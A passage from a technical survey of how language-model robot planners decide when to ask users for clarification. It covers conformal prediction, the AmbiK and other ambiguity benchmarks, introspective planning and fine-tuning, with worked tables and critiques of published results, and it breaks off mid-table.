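An ambiguity label that depends on the robot's knowledge changes with every new planner. Once a planner has learned that "egg" in a recipe normally means a chicken egg, the command stops being ambiguous, even though its wording and the available eggs are the same. The choice between soup and rice stays ambiguous no matter how much the planner learns.

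Some cases fall in between. A cook who keeps goose eggs for baking might want them in the blender, so even a well-informed planner could not be certain. For such cases, the annotators considered whether they would ask for clarification if a stranger gave them the instruction. The answer varies between households and countries, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that AmbiK reflects the norms of English-speaking kitchens. An engineer could put the same question to several people and record how their answers split, which avoids the problems that Stutz and colleagues found with majority labels.

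AmbiK can help diagnose why a robot asks for help because it mixes preference tasks with common-sense tasks. In both, the command leaves out one detail and several objects fit its words, but the robot should ask about the preference tasks and act on the common-sense tasks without asking. A robot that asks equally often about both can't tell the user's unstated wishes from its own lack of knowledge.

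### What each measure reveals

Liang and colleagues introduced a measure for each of three errors that success and help rates do not separate. A robot may ask for help when the task is unambiguous, act confidently but wrongly, or ask about an ambiguous task but offer the wrong choices. In their example of the third error, a robot that has to bring a soda keeps Coke, Sprite and an apple in its prediction set. The robot is right to ask, but it should not offer the apple as a choice.

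Ten invented cases, arranged in five pairs, show how the measures work. Each of the first four pairs contains one ambiguous command. Both commands in the last pair are unambiguous because only the plastic bowl can go in the microwave. Both robots follow KnowNo's rule for when to ask.

| Command | Valid options | User wants | Robot A's set | Robot B's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the bowl | soup, rice | rice | soup, rice | soup |
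| Heat the soup | soup | soup | soup | soup, rice |
| Bring the soda | Coke, Sprite | Sprite | Coke, Sprite, apple | Coke |
| Bring the Coke | Coke | Coke | Coke | Coke, Sprite |
| Put the spoon in the drawer | top, middle | top | top, middle | top |
| Put the spoon in the top drawer | top | top | top | top, middle |
| Make tea | green, black | black | green, black | green, black |
| Make green tea | green | green | green | green |
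| Microwave the bowl | plastic | plastic | plastic, metal | metal |
| Microwave the plastic bowl | plastic | plastic | plastic | plastic, metal |

Each robot asks five questions. Robot A asks about all four ambiguous commands and one clear one, while Robot B asks about one ambiguous command and four clear ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Robot A | Robot B | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
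| Help rate | Sets with more than one option, out of all cases | 5/10 | 5/10 | None by itself; it measures the user's workload |
| Success rate | Sets that contain what the user wants, out of all cases | 10/10 | 7/10 | The intended action is missing |
| Exact set rate | Sets equal to the list of valid options, out of all cases | 8/10 | 2/10 | Any option is missing or does not belong |
| Non-compliant contamination rate | Sets with an option that departs from the command, out of all cases | 1/10 | 4/10 | The question offers irrelevant choices |
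| Unsafe contamination rate | Sets with an unsafe option, out of all cases | 1/10 | 2/10 | The robot considers or offers a dangerous action |
| Over-ask rate | Questions about unambiguous commands, out of all unambiguous commands | 1/6 | 4/6 | Needless questions |
| Overstep rate | Wrong actions taken without asking, out of all actions taken without asking | 0/5 | 3/5 | Confident mistakes |
| Unsafe rate | Unsafe actions taken without asking, out of all cases | 0/10 | 1/10 | Confident and dangerous mistakes |

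The overstep rate counts only cases in which the robot acts, so a robot that asks nine times and acts once, wrongly, has an overstep rate of 100%. Because this can make a cautious robot look reckless, a tester should give the counts as well as the percentages. The definition of help rate also leaves out empty sets, although KnowNo asks for help when its set is empty, so it is safer to count those questions separately.

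Luck affects some of the measures. Robot B guessed the top drawer and happened to be right. If the users had also wanted soup and Coke, its success rate would rise to 9/10 and its overstep rate would fall to 1/5, even though its behaviour would be the same. Its exact set rate would stay at 2/10. A useful addition to the measures of Liang and colleagues is the share of ambiguous commands on which the robot acts without asking. This share is zero for Robot A and three out of four for Robot B, whatever the users wanted.

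Plotting success against help rate at many thresholds gives a fuller comparison than a single threshold, but the help rate still combines needed and needless questions. None of these measures can show the cause unless the test cases are labeled for it. Robot A's needless question counts as over-asking, and the engineer can trace it to missing knowledge about metal only because the case was written to test that knowledge.

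### What AmbiK's experiments found

Ivanova and colleagues tested three conformal methods on AmbiK with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The first was KnowNo. The second, LAP, multiplies each option's score by estimates of whether the action is possible and safe. The third, LofreeCP, uses repeated answers instead of the model's probabilities. The two baselines, both from the KnowNo paper, were the simple prompt for a label of "certain" or "uncertain" and the robot that never asks. They calibrated the methods on 100 examples for a success level of 80% and tested on 800.

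The table shows selected results. The middle columns show help rates. The last column shows what Ivanova and colleagues call ambiguity differentiation, which is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous version gets the larger prediction set. For the simple prompt, it is the share in which only the ambiguous version is labeled "uncertain".

| Method | Model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety | Pairs told apart |
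|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| KnowNo | Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% | 29% |
| KnowNo | Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| LAP | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% | 40% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% | 28% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% | 20% |
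| LofreeCP | Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| LofreeCP | Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% | 44% |
| Certain/uncertain prompt | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Certain/uncertain prompt | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

No row shows the pattern of a good robot, which would have 100% under preferences and low numbers elsewhere. Many robots never asked, one nearly always did, and those in between asked at roughly the same rate whatever the type of command. LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 even asked less often about preferences than about clear commands. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to overconfidence, since the GPT models in particular gave their first choice a much higher score than the other options.

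They also measured *set size correctness*, which is the number of options in both the prediction set and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them. They computed it only for preferences about objects, and no method reached 20%. If the correct set holds two mugs and the robot keeps only one of them, it scores 50%. An average below 20% therefore means that the sets often contained none of the right objects, so the planners were failing at more than deciding when to ask.

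In the table, KnowNo and LAP both reach 40% on telling pairs apart, and the simple prompt reaches 17%. This contradicts the conclusion in the text that no method except LofreeCP reaches even 10%. The sentence and the numbers are the same in the preprint and the published version.

The help rates do not fit these numbers either. A pair counts as told apart only if the clear command's set is not empty and the ambiguous command's set is larger. The ambiguous command's set must therefore hold at least two options, which means the robot must ask for help. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 never asked, yet it is reported to have told 27% of pairs apart. LAP with Llama-3-8B also could not have told 40% of pairs apart with help rates of 8% to 9%. At least one of the two sets of numbers must have been calculated differently than described.

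The measure has a weakness, because it does not count pairs in which the *clear* command gets the larger set. A method that returned one to four options at random would still give the ambiguous command the larger set in 37.5% of pairs. This is close to the 40% that KnowNo scored with Llama-3-8B, where its help rates were nearly the same for every type. Testers should also report how often the clear command gets the larger set.

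The right target is not 100% either. A planner that knows about eggs and microwave-safe plates would usually keep one option for both versions of a common-sense or safety pair. If it had larger sets only for preferences, it would tell apart about 42% of the pairs, which would be ideal behaviour. In the ten cases above, Robot A would get credit for all five pairs, including the one in which it asks needlessly about the metal bowl. If it learned about metal, its score would fall to four out of five.

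A simple accuracy score can mislead in the opposite way. Ivanova and colleagues count a question as correct on preference tasks and as an error on all others. Under this rule, a robot that never asks would be right on 79% of the 2,000 tasks, since only the 420 preference tasks call for a question. They avoid this problem by reporting the score for each type separately, so such a robot would score 0% on preferences and 100% on the rest. The rule also counts every question about safety as an error, although they consider such questions more acceptable.

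In most cases, the simple prompt's answers matched the intended action better than the conformal methods' answers did. With GPT-3.5, its answers to clear commands contained 69% of the keywords for what the user intended, compared with 28% for KnowNo. For preferences, the figures were 34% and 6%. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the simple prompt may be more effective. But with this prompt the model never asked for help, so the advantage is limited to naming the action and doesn't extend to deciding when to ask.

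The set-up may also affect parts of the comparison. The preprint's prompts give KnowNo four lettered options and omit its fifth, which stands for an action not listed. The robot that never asks scored 0% on intended keywords with every model, although it chooses its action using the same prompt as the certain/uncertain method. Scores of 0% and 69% from the same prompt suggest a scoring problem.

Ivanova and colleagues reproduced KnowNo's earlier behaviour on its own mobile-robot tasks. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked for help in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%, compared with 86% and 87% in the original. The same method and model asked most of the time on one dataset and never on the other, so a robot's help rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. AmbiK's pairs and labels are a good basis for new tests, but its published scores need a rerun before anyone uses them to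 rank methods.

### Newer benchmarks and newer models

The models in AmbiK's experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and several benchmarks from 2026 test ambiguity with newer models or in richer scenes. The largest is Ambi3D, by Ding and colleagues, with 22,081 commands in 703 scanned indoor scenes. About half are ambiguous because several objects fit the noun, an adjective such as "large" is relative, "left" depends on the viewpoint, or the verb is vague ("deal with the cup"). Ding and colleagues found that current language models for 3D scenes and video could not reliably tell ambiguous commands from clear ones.

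The Ambi3D paper objects to methods that judge ambiguity from a model's confidence, since a model may be confident about an ambiguous command and uncertain about a clear one. Instead, three people labeled each command, and the dataset includes only commands on which all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out the commands that people disagree about, which a household robot will also hear. The labels are also only "ambiguous" or "unambiguous", so Ambi3D can't show whether a wrong classification led to a bad question or whether the robot should have refused.

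Two smaller benchmarks differ in what they count as failure. In *ProGAL-VLA* (2026), a robot given an ambiguous command such as "pick up the block" passes only if it requests clarification. It fails if it acts, even if it picks the block the user had in mind. This rules out passing by a lucky guess, but any clarification request passes, whatever the robot asks. *SG-CoT* (2026) reports detection and task success separately. A robot that asks the wrong question gets credit for detecting the ambiguity but fails the task, so the gap between the two scores shows the effect of bad questions. For clear commands, however, detection counts as correct only if the whole action sequence is right. A planner that rightly doesn't ask but then plans badly loses points for detection, so the detection score also reflects the planner's lack of knowledge.

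Derner comes closest to testing AmbiK's tasks on current models. He combined the 171 screened pairs with unsafe and infeasible household commands and tested small models from three families (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a short reasoning step. He scored their decisions with penalties of 1 point for asking about a clear command, 5 for acting on an ambiguous one and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one.

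When a plain prompt told the models to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", they chose "ask" for 23% of the household test commands on average, close to the 20% that were ambiguous. But their average penalty was 0.83 points per command, about three times that of Derner's own method (0.28), which chose "ask" for 29%. The comparison favours Derner's method because it was fitted on 432 labelled commands and the plain prompt on none. Derner's method also carried out only 72% of the clear commands, against 92% for the plain prompt, so part of its lower penalty comes from more caution.

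The results also depend heavily on who wrote the test. A conformal rule adapted from KnowNo incurred an average penalty of 0.40 points per command on the household set and 0.05 on quadruples written for a factory cell and a delivery robot. The quadruples may be easier, since a language model drafted them and their scenes list every object. The household labels may also be less certain. In a blind check, Derner agreed with 99 of 100 factory labels and 98 of 100 delivery robot labels, but with only 70 of 80 labels from the AmbiK pairs he kept. A robot that disagrees with a doubtful label may be right, so an engineer who writes a new test should have someone else check a sample of its labels blind.

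In the second round of Derner's test, a scripted person answers the robot's questions, clarifying the ambiguous commands but confirming all the others with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." This checks whether a robot that asks about an unsafe command will then carry it out because the user insists. A cheaper version of Derner's method once carried out an unsafe command in this way.

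## Introspective planning: reasoning from past examples before calibration

When a robot asks whether to microwave the plastic bowl or the metal one, its planner lacks a fact about metal, and calibration cannot supply that fact. One remedy is to give the planner such facts before calibrating it, so that its remaining questions are mostly about what the user wants. Liang and colleagues take this approach in a method called introspective planning. Before scoring its options, the planner reads a few worked examples from similar past commands and writes out its reasoning. The stated aim is to match the model's uncertainty to the ambiguity inherent in the task.

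### Building the knowledge base

The method starts from 400 past cases. Each has a command, a scene description and a list of every valid action, which a person has to supply. The list has two or more entries when the command is ambiguous.

In one stored case, a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave are on the counter, and the command is "Place the bowl in the microwave, please." The model first writes four candidate actions: put the metal bowl in the microwave (A), put the plastic bowl in the metal bowl (B), put the plastic bowl in the microwave (C), and put the metal bowl in the plastic bowl (D). As in KnowNo, the last option (E) stands for an action not listed.

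A second prompt gives the model the correct answer, C, and requests an explanation. The model's explanation is that the command doesn't specify a bowl, but "microwaves are not designed to contain metal", which leaves the plastic one. Justifying a known answer is easier than finding it. When the command is "Put that drink in the top drawer" and the counter holds an orange soda and a Pepsi, the prompt gives both drinks as correct, and the explanation is that the command doesn't specify which one.

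Finally, a program called Sentence-BERT turns the command into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The knowledge base stores the scene, the options, the explanation and the valid letters under that embedding, which is computed from the command alone.

### From a new command to a calibrated set

Suppose a user now says "heat the bowl in the microwave", with a plastic bowl on the left of the counter and a metal one on the right. The method compares the embedding $e$ of this command with each stored embedding $e_i$ by their cosine similarity,

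$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e_i) = \frac{e \cdot e_i}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It puts the three most similar cases into the prompt, probably including the stored case about the bowls. The model then writes options for the new scene and reasons about which of them are valid. If it applies the point about metal, it concludes that only the left bowl should go in.

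The procedure can end in two ways. In *direct prediction*, the model lists the letters of all the actions it considers valid, and the robot acts if there is one letter and asks if there are more. The alternative is to calibrate. The prompt then asks for a single letter, as in KnowNo, and the nonconformity score of calibration case $i$ is

$$s_i = 1 - \hat f(z_i \mid x_i, A_i, k_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the command and scene, $A_i$ the candidate actions, $k_i$ the explanation the model has just written and $z_i$ the action the user meant. The only change from KnowNo's score is that the model has read its own explanation before it chooses a letter. The threshold is the same quantile as before.

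In an illustration by Liang and colleagues, the quantile is 0.85, so every option with a probability of at least 0.15 stays in the set. Without an explanation, the plastic bowl scores 0.44 and the metal one 0.41, so both stay in the set. With a good explanation, the scores might be 0.93 and 0.03, so only the plastic bowl stays in the set and the robot heats it without asking.

Bad explanations make the sets larger but do not reduce coverage, because the calibration cases go through the same retrieval and reasoning as new commands. However, the engineer has to keep the calibration cases out of the knowledge base. If a calibration command could retrieve its own entry, the prompt would contain the right answer, and the resulting cut-off would be too high for new commands.

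### Why the ambiguous options should stay

If the metal bowl were replaced with a second plastic one, one bowl would hold soup and the other rice. No stored example indicates which food this user wants, so the model should label both actions valid, and both should stay in the set. Using the explanations would then remove options included because the planner lacks knowledge and keep those included because the command is ambiguous.

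The calibration can undo part of this. The final prompt allows only one letter as an answer, so valid options have to share the probability, and three equally likely ones get at most 0.33 each. To keep all the valid options, the cut-off must be no higher than their lowest score. But good explanations raise the cut-off for every command, and in the calibration with 19 cases, such a rise removed both a needless question and a needed one.

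Retrieval can also return a misleading example. Liang and colleagues describe a robot told to put "the bowl" on the cooktop, again with a metal bowl and a plastic one to choose from. This time the metal bowl is right, because plastic isn't safe on a hot surface. The command is worded much like the microwave one, so each case could easily retrieve the other, which has the opposite answer. The model will still choose correctly if it follows the example's reasoning, but if it just copies the answer, it will put the plastic bowl on the cooktop. The soup and rice cases have a similar problem. Because the method searches by command alone, it retrieves the same three examples whether the second bowl is metal or plastic, and an example in which one bowl was clearly right may lead the model to choose one here too.

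Some stored explanations give the right answer without a useful reason. In a case about warming food on a plate, the explanation names the valid options, a plastic plate and a ceramic one, but doesn't say why a third plate, made of melamine, is unsuitable. A planner that doesn't know about melamine learns nothing it could apply to a melamine bowl. In an unfamiliar scene, there may be no relevant example, but the method still retrieves three because it sets no minimum similarity.

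### The Safe Mobile Manipulation test

To test the method on cases like these, Liang and colleagues extended KnowNo's kitchen tasks into a benchmark called Safe Mobile Manipulation. It adds trays, pans, plates, clothes and electronic devices, along with an oven, a grill, a deep fryer and a freezer. Three kinds of command involve safety:

- Some sound ambiguous but have one safe answer, such as "place the tray in the oven" with a metal and a plastic tray.
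- Others leave several safe answers. A user asks for cookies, and both the glass tray and the metal tray can go in the oven, but the plastic one can't.
- The rest are clear and dangerous, such as "put the metal bowl in the microwave".

By the definitions used here, the tray command tests for planner ignorance and the metal bowl command is an unsafe request. The cookie command is a doubtful case of ambiguity, because a robot with the exact set would ask "glass or metal?" when most people who want cookies don't care which. For dangerous commands, the prompt tells the model to choose the unlisted option, so a refusal looks the same as a case where the right action is missing from the list.

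The main comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, 400 calibration cases, 200 test cases and a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo's sets matched the list of valid actions in 37.5% of cases, compared with 58.0% for introspective planning with calibration. KnowNo asked needless questions on 51.3% of unambiguous commands, and introspective planning did so on 6.4%. These percentages are consistent with 78 unambiguous commands, which would mean 40 needless questions for KnowNo and 5 for introspective planning. Of the actions the robot took without asking, 35.3% were wrong with KnowNo and 21.6% with introspective planning.

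The drop in over-asking is the best evidence that explanations fill gaps in the planner's knowledge. The overstep rate is much less reassuring, because a robot that is wrong in more than a fifth of the actions it takes without help is not safe to leave unsupervised around hazards such as an oven.

Without calibration, introspective planning did far better, with exact sets in 93.0% of cases. Its lists contained what the user wanted 96.5% of the time, well above the 85% target, although that rate isn't guaranteed on new commands. Calibrating to 85% made the planner worse because it raised the cut-off until the lists missed what the user wanted almost as often as the target allowed. The higher cut-off could also exclude valid options for ambiguous commands. If 78 commands were unambiguous, the uncalibrated planner must have found the exact set for at least 108 of the 122 ambiguous ones, while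 the calibrated planner may have found it for as few as 43.

The form of the final question probably contributes to this gap. Direct prediction lets the model name two letters when two actions are valid, while calibration makes it split its probability between them. In an early version of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo was asked directly for the valid options with an ordinary prompt and no knowledge base, and it reached 73.5% exact sets on the same benchmark. That is more than introspective planning achieved with calibration, although the success rate of 82.5% was slightly below the target.

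A higher target might bring back some of the lost options, but it can also let in invalid ones. When the target was near 100% on the task of moving blocks and bowls around a table, a few very hard cases pushed the cut-off so low that the sets filled up with invalid actions.

### Where the questions disappeared

The early version also reports tests on 200 unambiguous and 200 ambiguous commands from the original kitchen tasks. These tests show whether a method cuts needless questions or needed ones. A good robot would have a help rate near 0% on unambiguous commands and near 100% on ambiguous ones.

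| Method | GPT-3.5, clear | GPT-3.5, ambiguous | GPT-4 Turbo, clear | GPT-4 Turbo, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo (85% target) | 67.0% | 86.5% | 36.5% | 85.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, fixed examples | 32.5% | 92.0% | 16.5% | 89.0% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 12.0% | 74.0% | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| Auto-CoT | 2.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% | 89.0% |
| Introspective planning, uncalibrated | 14.5% | 97.5% | 1.0% | 90.5% |

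Retrieval-Q-CoT and Auto-CoT also use examples with explanations, but the model wrote those explanations without seeing the right answers. Retrieval-Q-CoT selects the examples most similar to the command, and Auto-CoT selects a varied group. With GPT-3.5, both made the robot ask much less about clear commands, but it also stopped asking about at least a quarter of the ambiguous ones. Liang and colleagues attribute these methods' confident errors to misleading reasoning in the examples. Introspective planning cut needless questions about as well as Retrieval-Q-CoT while keeping nearly all the needed ones, so it matters that the model sees the right answers before it writes the explanations.

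With GPT-4 Turbo, every method that reasons asked about roughly 89% of the ambiguous commands, but the methods still differed in how many needless questions they asked. A stronger model seems to need less help to recognise ambiguity. Only KnowNo was calibrated in this comparison, so the table shows the effect of the explanations, not of the whole procedure.

The stored answers still made a large difference for knowledge about safety. On a test with only safety-related commands, GPT-4 Turbo included an unsafe option in 31% of its sets when it just listed the valid actions. Step-by-step reasoning does not help a planner that lacks the relevant fact, and here it raised the rate to 54%. The rate was 40% with Retrieval-Q-CoT and 6% with introspective planning.

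### New objects and smaller knowledge bases

Liang and colleagues tested whether introspective planning works beyond its stored cases by giving it 100 commands with unfamiliar objects and instructions. In the early version's results for GPT-4 Turbo, the rate of exact sets fell from 94.5% on the original tasks to 84.0% on the new commands, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 92.0%. Retrieval-Q-CoT produced exact sets for 76.0% of the new commands. With GPT-3.5, introspective planning produced exact sets for 73.0%, and the next best method for 52.0%.

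These results are for direct prediction, so they don't show how calibrated sets would behave in a new kitchen, where the coverage guarantee no longer applies. The scenes may also not be very new. In one example, the user wants a drink with caffeine and a citrus flavour, and the counter holds sparkling water, grape soda and Mountain Dew. The retrieved cases are about drinks that aren't too sweet, aren't too carbonated or contain caffeine, so the prompt already shows how to reason about the new brands. Moving the robot from an office kitchen to a workshop would be a harder test.

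The knowledge base can be fairly small. Liang and colleagues tested sizes from 10 entries upwards with GPT-3.5. On the original kitchen tasks, 100 entries were enough, and going above 200 brought no further improvement. On the tasks with safety cases, adding entries helped at first, but the improvement was limited beyond 200. The stored and test commands came from the same families of tasks and involved mostly the same objects, so 200 entries may not be enough for a real household.

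### The cause is still missing

Introspective planning improves the sets, but the robot still receives only a set. In the early version of the paper, Liang and colleagues say that the method cannot distinguish overconfident from underconfident predictions, and that it does not adequately separate uncertainty about safety from uncertainty about what the user asked for. They warn that these limitations could lead to unsafe behaviour in safety-critical systems. A later version includes the over-ask and overstep rates among its main measures. These rates measure the two kinds of error on a labelled test, but they cannot be calculated for a new command, which has no label.

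The written explanation may not reliably show whether the command was ambiguous or the planner lacked knowledge. In the stored bowl example, the explanation describes the command as "ambiguous" but then resolves it with a fact about metal, which makes it a case of planner ignorance. A program that searched explanations for that word would send the user a needless question. The method also doesn't check that the explanation matches the probabilities, so the model may write that only the plastic bowl is safe and still give the metal one a probability of 0.20, enough to keep it in the set.

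Liang and colleagues also tried calibrating for the complete list of valid actions instead of the one action the user wants. This variant keeps whole lists as candidates, so for the two bowls it might keep "plastic" and "plastic or metal". It guarantees that the kept lists include the correct one at the chosen rate. With five options there are 31 possible lists. The procedure doesn't identify which of the kept lists is correct, so the robot merges them and asks for help when the merged list has more than one action, as it would again with the metal bowl.

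At targets from 70% to 95%, this variant asked fewer needless questions with introspective planning than with the two other methods tested. But it did not produce a single reliable list of valid actions, and the main results use ordinary calibration. Introspective planning also did poorly in a later comparison with CURE, which estimates ambiguity and ignorance separately.

### Fine-tuning the planner for smaller sets

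Introspective planning changes the planner's input but not its weights. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2026) instead fine-tunes the planner so that it produces fewer sets with more than one option. Wang, Sun and Dobriban's score has a similar goal but works on a planner that is already trained.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for large sets:

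$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big(-\log p_j + \lambda\, \psi(p_j)\,\big[r_j - \tau\big]_+\Big)$$

Each batch has $B$ training examples. In example $j$, $p_j$ is the probability of the correct action and $r_j$ is the highest probability among the other actions. The cut-off for the prediction set is $\tau$, and $[\ ]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The factor $\psi(p_j)$ is 1 if the correct action is in the set and 0 if it isn't, though training uses a smooth version of this step function. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the planner changes during training, the procedure regularly recomputes $\tau$ on a calibration set.

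Suppose the plastic bowl is correct and has a probability of 0.44, the metal bowl has 0.41, and the cut-off is 0.21. Both bowls are in the set, so the penalty is $\lambda(0.41 - 0.21) = 0.20\lambda$. Training lowers the metal bowl's probability until it drops out of the set. If the plastic bowl were at 0.10, it would be outside the set and there would be no penalty. Only the cross-entropy would act, raising the probability of the correct action. Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because their model learned nothing from an earlier loss, which penalised large sets even when they lacked the correct action. The model began with confident wrong answers, for which the earlier loss gave almost no signal about how to improve.

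The experiments used BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid world with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. An agent carries out commands such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" by choosing among six actions, including turning, moving forward and picking something up. The planner was Gemma3-1B, a small language model. The experiments used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for validation. The last column shows the share of missions that the planner completed without asking for help.

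| Test | Fine-tuning | Mean set size | Help rate (steps) | Coverage (missions) | Missions without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% target | Ordinary | 1.037 | 3.7% | 96.1% | 76.3% |
| 85% target | CoFineLLM | 1.010 | 1.0% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| 95% target | Ordinary | 1.138 | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| 95% target | CoFineLLM | 1.109 | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| New layouts and objects, 95% target | Ordinary | 1.131 | 11.7% | 95.1% | 58.9% |
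| New layouts and objects, 95% target | CoFineLLM | 1.072 | 6.0% | 98.1% | 71.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the planner kept all six actions at every step and always asked for help. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate to 12.7% at the 95% target, and the penalty lowered it by another 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report this second drop as a 23.67% reduction, relative to the 12.7%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the planner the task. The penalty helped in every setting, but by only about 1 point at a 96% target. The test on new layouts had only 80 missions, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and toy cars.

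Coverage was 97%, well above the 85% target, although a threshold set from 400 calibration missions should normally give coverage much closer to the target. This may be because the agent can often reach an object by more than one route, and the validation accepted plans that the calibration labels would have counted as wrong.

### Can training remove a needed question?

The tests with CoFineLLM cannot show whether the planner still asks for help when it needs the user to clarify a command. The commands name the object that the agent should find, and the calibration data contain one correct action for each step. When the planner is unsure whether to turn left or go forward, the user has no preference to reveal. A lower help rate is therefore an improvement in these tests, but it might not be in a kitchen, where a command can be ambiguous.

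The objective itself is a reason for concern. Suppose a planner is trained on many cases with the same command and the same scene, containing soup and rice. The user meant the soup in 55% of cases and the rice in 45%, but each case is labelled with only one correct action. Let the cut-off be 0.40 and $\lambda$ be 0.1, the value in the main experiments. If the planner's probabilities match how often users meant each item, it gives 0.55 to the soup and 0.45 to the rice, so both stay in the set and the robot asks.

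| Planner's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Average penalty | Total loss | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup 0.55, rice 0.45 | 0.6881 | 0.095 | 0.6976 | Asks |
| Soup 0.61, rice 0.39 | 0.6956 | 0 | 0.6956 | Heats the soup |

The second planner has the lower loss, although its probabilities are less accurate and the robot is wrong for 45% of the users. The penalty is zero for users who want soup because rice is no longer in the set. It is also zero for users who want rice, because the formula ignores cases whose correct action is missing. This feature helps the planner learn at the start, but it also lets the planner drop a valid reading without penalty.

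The difference in this example is small and depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.20, the accurate probabilities would have the lower loss. Training moves in small steps, so it may never produce the second planner. If the calibration set contains many ambiguous commands, recalibrating after training can lower the cut-off enough to include the rice again. If it contains few, the errors on those commands stay within the allowed error rate, and the coverage figure does not reveal the problem.

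An engineer using such a penalty for a kitchen robot could label each training case with all its valid actions, as introspective planning does, and count only invalid actions as rivals. The penalty would then never apply to soup and rice appearing in the same set, but it would still apply to the metal bowl appearing with the plastic one. Nobody has tested this change, and the single-label cross-entropy loss would also need careful handling. Engineers could test it on pairs of clear and ambiguous commands. If it works, the fine-tuned robot should ask less often than before about the clear commands and just as often about the ambiguous ones.

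## Estimating ambiguity and ignorance separately

Introspective planning and fine-tuning give the robot a single list of options. Other methods try to score the command's ambiguity and the planner's lack of knowledge separately, so the robot can tell when to question the user and when to look for missing knowledge elsewhere.

### What learning the user's meaning would remove

Ambiguity accounts for the uncertainty about the next action that would disappear if the robot learned exactly what the user meant. Any remaining uncertainty has another source, usually the planner's ignorance.

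*Entropy* puts numbers on this. If a planner gives action $y$ the probability $p(y)$, its entropy is $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ bits. This is 0 when the planner is certain and 1 when two actions are equally likely. Let $x$ be the command and the scene, $Y$ the action and $Z$ the interpretation, meaning one fully specified reading of what the user may want. Then

$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid x)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,H(Y\mid x,z)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

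The mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid x)$ is the average drop in entropy when the interpretation becomes known. The remainder is the average entropy the planner would still have. The total entropy is 1 bit in each row of the table.

| Scene | Possible meanings | Planner's choice, given the meaning | Ambiguity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup on the left, rice on the right | Soup or rice, equally likely | Certain: left for soup, right for rice | 1 bit | 0 |
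| Plastic bowl on the left, metal on the right | Heat the food safely | Left 0.5, right 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Soup and rice, but the planner sometimes confuses the bowls | Soup or rice, equally likely | Correct bowl 0.9, other bowl 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

The planner's overall probability is 0.5 for each bowl in all three rows, so KnowNo would return the same set and ask the same question.

The remainder can also come from choices the user doesn't care about. If a user wants tea and would accept either of two mugs, a planner that splits its probability evenly between the mugs also has 1 bit left over. An engineer should therefore merge actions that the user would accept equally before computing the entropy.

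The ambiguity term ignores differences in meaning that don't affect the action, which is useful for a robot. The user may want the soup for themselves or for a guest, but the robot heats the same bowl either way, so the term is zero and the robot doesn't need to ask. The robot can also use this term to rank possible questions by how much their answers would reduce the ambiguity.

### Varying the input instead of the model

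Older methods estimate ignorance by comparing several models. For a *deep ensemble*, engineers train copies of a network from different starting points and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign that they have learned too little. Training many large language models costs too much, and with a single model there is nothing to compare. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual formula then sets the disagreement to zero and counts all the uncertainty as noise in the task, including the part that comes from missing knowledge.

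In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the model fixed and vary its input. A language model writes several clarifications of a question, such as that "this country" refers to the US in "Who is the president of this country?" They add each clarification to the question in turn and draw ten answers from the answering model. Another prompt groups answers that mean the same thing, and each group's share of the answers is used as its probability. Disagreement between the clarified versions gives the ambiguity term, and the entropy within each version, averaged across versions, gives the remaining uncertainty.

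In the kitchen, "heat the bowl" might be clarified as "the user wants the soup" or "the user wants the rice". If all ten answers given the soup clarification choose the left bowl, and all ten given the rice clarification choose the right bowl, the method estimates 1 bit of ambiguity and no remaining uncertainty.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on language tasks, using GPT-3.5 to generate the answers. They drew 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset with labels for ambiguous questions, and built a second dataset, AmbigInst, by having ChatGPT write ambiguous instructions. The table gives the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen ambiguous item scores higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one (50% for guessing).

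| Signal for ambiguity | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
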